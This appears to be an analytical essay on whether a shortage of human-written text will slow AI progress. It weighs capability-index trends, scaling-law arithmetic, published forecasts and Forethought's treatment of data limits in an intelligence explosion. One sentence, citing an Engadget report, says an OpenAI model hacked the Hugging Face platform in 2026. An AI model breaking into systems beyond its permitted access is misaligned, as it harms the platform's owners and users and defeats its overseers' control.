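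Which reading is right matters for the question of data. A jump at Mythos would suggest that a bigger base model still brings large gains, because Mythos is Anthropic's largest family of models. A change in slope would suggest faster research of every kind, including research on data.

Marcus offers a third explanation in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that Mythos is not far above the ECI trend and that much recent improvement probably came from tools, such as programs that run and verify a model's code, rather than from larger models. Like Aschenbrenner's unhobbling, these tools need little new text, but Marcus is far more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner about where language models are heading.

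Researchers may also find it harder to track the trend in future. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Steady growth and the data limit

The ECI has gained more than 20 points since 2024, the year in which, according to Musk, developers used up human knowledge. If he was right and progress depended on new human text, the ECI should have levelled off soon afterwards. Its rise therefore contradicts the strongest version of the pessimistic view.

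Pretraining could still have faced a shortage. OpenAI's base models hardly improved for nearly three years, yet the ECI rose faster in the second half of that period than it had before. A lack of text could have held back pretraining in the same way without showing up in the index, as long as post-training made up the difference.

Most developers probably hadn't reached the limit of available data. IT之家, citing Kaplan's article, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations correspond to about 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the roughly 100 trillion distinct, usable tokens on the indexed web. A developer with that budget would need all 100 trillion only if it trained on 600 tokens per parameter. Small models are often trained at higher ratios, but with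 smaller budgets. Steady progress up to 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when developers want several hundred trillion tokens.

The index also can't show whether progress is getting more expensive. Developers have spent much more on chips, tasks and research staff every year, and a moderate shortage of text could have raised the cost of each additional point without changing the number of points gained per year. Comparing loss, compute and the number of unique tokens across a series of frontier models would be a much better test, but closed laboratories have published at most part of that information.

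The index also doesn't cover all kinds of work equally. Tests need answers that someone can score, so they favour mathematics, programming and factual questions. Models could be improving quickly on these but very little on laboratory work or the financial analyst's judgement of growth rates, where good examples should be scarcest.

Even a clear slowdown in AI progress would now be hard to interpret. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI decided in August 2026 to slow its development of frontier models after one of them hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Decisions like this would slow progress whether or not text was scarce.

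## What a data limit would do to forecasts

A forecaster who expects a shortage of text has to estimate how long each remedy would postpone it. Training sets grew 2.4-fold a year until 2024. If that growth continued, a method that makes the same text worth m times as much would postpone the shortage by

delay in years = ln m / ln 2.4

The table applies the formula to three savings that researchers have reported. The last column uses growth of 1.45-fold a year, the slower rate implied by the sizes of the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4 training sets.

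| Saving | Multiplier | Delay at 2.4-fold growth | Delay at 1.45-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 5 | 1.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Mixing in rewritten web text, upper figure | 10 | 2.6 years | 6.2 years |
| Ensembling in mathematical midtraining | 17.5 | 3.3 years | 7.7 years |

These delays are probably too long. All three savings come from small models, and the last comes from a single subject. A forecaster also can't safely multiply them together, because two methods may extract the same information from the text. The formula leaves out compute, which ensembling needs in huge amounts, and it covers only the quantity of data, not skills that the corpus lacks.

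On the other hand, the formula assumes that each method helps only once. Suppose instead that developers learn to use text g times more efficiently every year. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and a usable stock worth 300 trillion, they would run short after

ln 30 / ln(2.4/g) years

With no improvement (g = 1), this gives 3.9 years until the shortage, as before. With g = 1.5 it gives 7.2 years, and if g reaches 2.4 the shortage never comes. A modest improvement every year can therefore delay the shortage longer than a large one-time improvement.

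### From a shortage to slower progress

A shortage of text would slow progress but not stop it, and the 2022 scaling law can be used to estimate roughly by how much. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with a model of 750 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, gets 400 times more compute but no more text. With the law's published constants, using all of that compute on a larger model would lower the loss only as much as 8 times more compute would if the amount of text could grow too. With Epoch AI's refitted constants, it would lower the loss as much as 33 times more compute would.

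How much a data limit would delay a forecast depends on what else is improving. At Aschenbrenner's rates, compute and better algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude take four years. If the amount of training text stopped growing, compute would contribute only 0.17 to 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, and the same progress would take five to six years with algorithms improving at the same rate.

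But better algorithms may depend on data too. In Patel and Han's experiment, better text accounted for about two thirds of the gains in pretraining efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude. If the gains from better text also stopped, four orders of magnitude would take roughly nine to twelve years. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes no repetition, no synthetic data and no further improvement in how developers select text. It also leaves out post-training, which could make up for some of the delay.

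### How published forecasts treat data

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, included data among four limits on the size of a training run in 2030. The others were electric power, chip manufacturing, and latency, meaning the delays that add up as chips process and exchange data. The paper concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible, which would exceed the training runs of the time by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Power would be the first constraint and chips the second.

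Data was the most uncertain of the four. According to The Decoder, the study estimated that developers would run out of text in about five years, but that images, video and audio could triple the supply and synthetic data could add more. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 820 trillion tokens. That is 2.7 times Epoch AI's median estimate of the effective stock of text, so if that median is right, the forecast holds only if other media or synthetic data can replace a lot of text.

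Epoch AI's later work puts more weight on compute. *AI in 2030* calls the scaling of compute the key to progress and lists data and algorithms among the other crucial factors, so it mostly treats data as part of the compute trend. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, updated in November 2026, still tracks the availability of data. It also reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If the compute used in training runs grew 2.6-fold a year, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters would require only 1.6 times as much text each year, so a fivefold saving in data would last 3.4 years instead of 1.8.

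The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, also accounts for data only through broader trends. It extrapolates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and models research progress from labour and compute. A data shortage would change the forecast only if the forecaster assumed slower growth in one of those trends. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists data as a possible cause of a slowdown before 2030 but says steady or faster progress is also plausible.

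Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes an expert panel's report every five years, is more definite about the limit. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, a main conclusion of its November 2026 report is that scaling is running into constraints on data and compute, so developers are turning to reasoning and to more computation when a model is used. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that new, high-quality data is what is in short supply and that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models.

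Neither summary gives a date or an amount for the data limit. The panel thinks the next five years could be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues, and it doesn't treat the limit as a reason to expect slow progress.

The most pessimistic of these forecasts, *Slowdown After 2028*, combines the data limit with a limit on money. In this forecast, natural text runs out around the time that growth in training compute becomes three to four times slower, after 2027 to 2029. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. If reasoning training mostly draws out existing abilities, and models haven't reached some crucial level of ability by around 2030, further progress could take decades.

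The related forecast *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts 2-gigawatt training systems in 2028, compared with 5 gigawatts if the 2022–2026 trend had continued. Compute would keep growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031, and then not much faster than chip performance per dollar.

However, the two limits partly offset each other. If compute grew fourfold a year and that growth then slowed by a factor of 3.5, the need for text at a fixed ratio would grow by about 22 percent a year. A fivefold saving in data would then cover eight years of that growth. A developer who can't afford larger runs doesn't need a larger corpus, so adding separate estimates of the two delays counts some of the slowdown twice.

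### Data in an intelligence explosion

Some forecasts expect AI systems to take over AI research and then improve themselves faster and faster. Forethought examines whether a lack of data would prevent this. It considers a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms drive progress while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. It places the start of the explosion at the point where a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone.

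The two together could do far more than either alone. Forethought very roughly estimates that they would supply ten times as much research labour. If half of research progress depends on labour and the rest on compute, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten). Overall AI progress, which also depends on compute, would be about twice as fast.

A shortage of data may delay that starting point considerably if skills from reinforcement learning transfer poorly, because developers would have to record researchers at work or build tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

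After that, the quantity of data matters less, because better software produces the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. Forethought expects two other data problems during the explosion.

Developers now improve the quality of training examples largely by collecting what skilled people already know. Once a model is better than those people, developers have to construct better examples from scratch, for instance by letting the model think for a long time about each one. This is possible because a hard problem is often easier to set and check than to solve, but it takes more work than collecting existing knowledge.

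The other problem is that people won't have written about techniques that AI systems have just invented. Models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it in different ways. A few AI-written papers about its replacement wouldn't teach a model nearly as much. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". Developers could reduce it by generating many varied examples or by finding training methods that need fewer.

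Forethought concludes that these problems would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating, and thinks it unlikely that they would more than double its length.

### Whether every stage is equally hard

This conclusion depends on the claim that a lack of human examples makes each stage harder by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, an intelligence explosion without data problems takes 4 months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If each stage takes 50 percent longer, the times become 6 months and 1.5 months, and progress still speeds up.

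| Handicap | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Both stages 1.5 times as long | 6 months | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| First stage 1.5 times, second stage 6 times as long | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |

In the last row, which isn't Forethought's, the handicap grows fourfold between the stages, which cancels the acceleration because the second stage would otherwise be a quarter as long as the first. Such a large increase seems unlikely. But if the stages would otherwise take four months and three months, an increase of only a third would be enough. The argument is therefore reliable only for people who already expect a steep acceleration.

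The handicap could grow. Forethought expects human experts to keep contributing examples and tests until fairly deep into the explosion, so the loss would be small at first and larger later. Checking may also get harder. A program can test a faster algorithm in minutes, but finding out whether a new research direction was wise may take many large experiments, and the compute for them isn't growing.

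The handicap could also shrink. AI systems could study everything written about a new technique and practise it in thousands of copies at once, which no human field can do. Once they can learn from few examples, it no longer matters that little has been written about the technique. Forethought points out that examples in many areas are already close to the level of the best people. If improving those examples has been getting gradually harder, the trend already includes that difficulty, and the difficulty would disappear once developers no longer depended on human examples.

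Patel and Han's results allow a rough test of Forethought's claim that the explosion would take at most twice as long. If two thirds of software progress comes from better data and those gains came half as fast, each stage would take about 1.5 times as long, the same as in Forethought's example. The time would double if data improved at a quarter of its former rate, and triple if data stopped improving. Patel and Han's results come from very small models and cover only pretraining, but they suggest that Forethought's limit would hold if data improvement slowed severely, but not if it stopped.

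Forethought identifies a different problem that it thinks could very plausibly prevent the acceleration. Some algorithms help more when developers train larger models on more data, and an explosion with a fixed supply of chips would lose part of that benefit. If progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, that would halve r, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate in such models. A forecaster who had estimated r at 1.5 would then have to lower it to 0.75 and expect no acceleration.

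Forethought classifies this as a compute limit because it would arise no matter how much data existed. That seems right, but it makes the larger claim less secure, because if r is already close to 1, data problems that reduce it slightly could matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that transformers' advantage grows with compute makes this concern more serious.

### Whether learning methods transfer

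For the rest of the economy, Forethought relies on AI systems inventing a method that learns as efficiently as people do. They would develop it on digital tasks inside a data centre, but it would also have to work in hospitals and factories. Trained models often do badly on unfamiliar tasks, but that doesn't necessarily mean the learning method would fail in those settings.

Forethought replies that a trained model differs from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered both games with the same learning method. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for the lives of hunters, yet people use it to learn string theory.

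The distinction is sound, but some of the examples support it better than others. AlphaZero learned each game separately from a huge number of matches, and the rules always settled who won. A transformer that learns from images also needs a great many of them. These cases show that a method can work in a new field, but Forethought's plan requires it to work there with little data and often without a clear test of success. Human learning is much better evidence, because a person can learn medicine or physics from a few years of study.

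AI companies also have an advantage over evolution, which did not select people for modern work. Forethought suggests that they develop a method on mathematics and programming, test it on very different tasks, such as using specialised accounting software, online games and government computer systems, and revise it until it works on all of them. Success would be good evidence that the method transfers, and a company could get this evidence before collecting any workplace data. The evidence would be weaker for work whose results take years to appear, such as choosing a growth rate.

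Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will become as efficient as human learning. It considers in-context learning more promising, particularly if models can store what they learn as internal "thoughts" instead of words. It also lists synthetic data based on real examples and a search for entirely new methods as other options.

A reader's comment on the newsletter version of the paper argues that a good researcher's judgement has to keep up as the field changes, which may itself require learning from few examples. If so, AI systems would need human-like efficiency before the explosion, rather than gaining it as a result. Forethought partly answers this in a note, where it expects human researchers to keep doing the parts of the work where data is scarce. AI systems working without them would need constant testing and very long reasoning to avoid serious mistakes in those parts,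 which would slow them down, but their advantages elsewhere would make up for it. That might be enough to start the acceleration, but as long as people did those parts, progress would depend on how fast they could work.

### Getting data from workplaces

If the new method exists, collecting enough data could be quick. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras. In four months they would record over 300 years of experience. A thousand analysts who each finish one spreadsheet per working day would produce about 85,000 recordings in that time. That is about a twelfth of the million in the pessimistic argument, so for common jobs a developer could also close the gap by recruiting 12,000 people. Rare jobs don't have that many workers, so a better learning method would be essential for them. To learn skills specific to a single position,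 the AI system would have to follow one person around, as an apprentice does.

Whether companies would cooperate is more uncertain. A company whose advantage comes from its private data has good reason not to let an AI developer train on that data and then sell the result to competitors. AI suppliers now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Forethought gives two replies. An AI developer could pay a company more for its data than the company ever expected to earn, perhaps in the developer's own shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy. Or the developer could agree that only that company may use the AI trained on its data. Forethought finds the second reply more convincing, but under exclusive deals nobody would pool data from different companies. A firm with 20 analysts would collect less than seven years of experience in four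 months, which is enough for a system that learns as efficiently as a person but far too little for today's models.

Even a deal that benefits everyone may fail. In one of Forethought's examples, companies that make bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data, total profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, and the third company can take $4 of that because everyone needs what it has. Each company would rather be the only holdout than accept an equal $3 share of the $9. Forethought doesn't know how realistic this example is. It assumes that each company's data is irreplaceable, but if there were several similar cheese makers, a developer could buy the data from another one.

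Competition should therefore make data easier to get in industries where many firms do much the same work, because once one firm uses AI successfully, the others will find it hard not to do the same. Forethought guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in these industries within a year of the explosion.

A year seems possible but short for office work. If recording takes four months, that leaves eight to negotiate access and to train and test the systems. Employees may resist being replaced, the law may protect customers' data, and established companies are often slow to adopt new technology. The guess is also about when AI will be able to do the work, and companies could take longer to use it. Physical work should take longer to automate than office work, and Epoch AI expects a similar lag in scientific research by 2030. Industries with little competition could take even longer to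 adopt AI.

### What each view predicts for 2027 to 2029

The three views imply different predictions, which outsiders can partly check. The table makes these differences concrete by extending current trends. Its thresholds aren't figures that proponents have committed to.

| Measure | Human text is running out | Skilled examples are scarce | Post-training sustains progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in loss from ten times more compute | Shrinks as text is reused | Stays steady on ordinary text | May shrink without slowing overall progress |
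| Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index | Falls well below 14 points a year | Stays near 14 points, because most tests cover well-documented skills | Stays at 14 points or more |
| Work that people rarely record | Improves slowly, like everything else | Improves after developers collect examples of it | Improves before they do |

The growth of training sets should make the first view testable within this period. If they grow 1.45-fold a year from DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens in 2026, they will reach about 48 trillion in 2027, 69 trillion in 2028 and 101 trillion in 2029. A single run would then use roughly all the distinct, usable text on the indexed web. At the old rate of 2.4-fold a year, training sets would pass that point in 2028. If developers reach it and each increase in compute still lowers the loss as much as before, the first view will have underestimated how well they could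 stretch or replace the text.

A developer could instead use more synthetic text and fewer new pages. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, synthetic data still isn't replacing real data in pretraining. If a leading model trained mostly on synthetic text kept improving in every field, that would be strong evidence against the first view.

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the capabilities index in September 2026. The best model would score about 209 in September 2029 if progress continued at 14 points a year, or 185 at the six points a year that non-reasoning models have gained. A result near the lower figure would fit the first view, but it could also occur because developers chose to slow down or couldn't get enough power. Comparing progress with the compute used would help separate these causes, for example if the 2028 training systems draw 2 gigawatts instead of 5.

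That comparison is difficult for the models that matter most because, according to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while training compute kept rising. If the undisclosed models are about the same size, the extra compute must have gone into something else, such as longer training on text or more reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't tell which.

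Researchers could distinguish the second view from the third by looking at work such as the analyst's valuation of a company. If scarce examples are the problem, models should improve abruptly in each occupation after developers buy recordings or build tasks for it, but remain weak in related occupations. Spending on recordings and tasks would have to keep rising as developers moved from one occupation to the next.

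If post-training can sustain progress, practice in mathematics and programming should also make models better at tasks for which developers have collected few examples. An independent group could test this by comparing models that share a base model but received different amounts of reinforcement learning. It would use private tasks from several occupations, graded by experienced people. Between 2027 and 2029, the later models should do better on those tasks at a similar cost per answer. If they improve only in the subjects they practised, or only by writing much longer answers, the third view will have failed one of its main tests.
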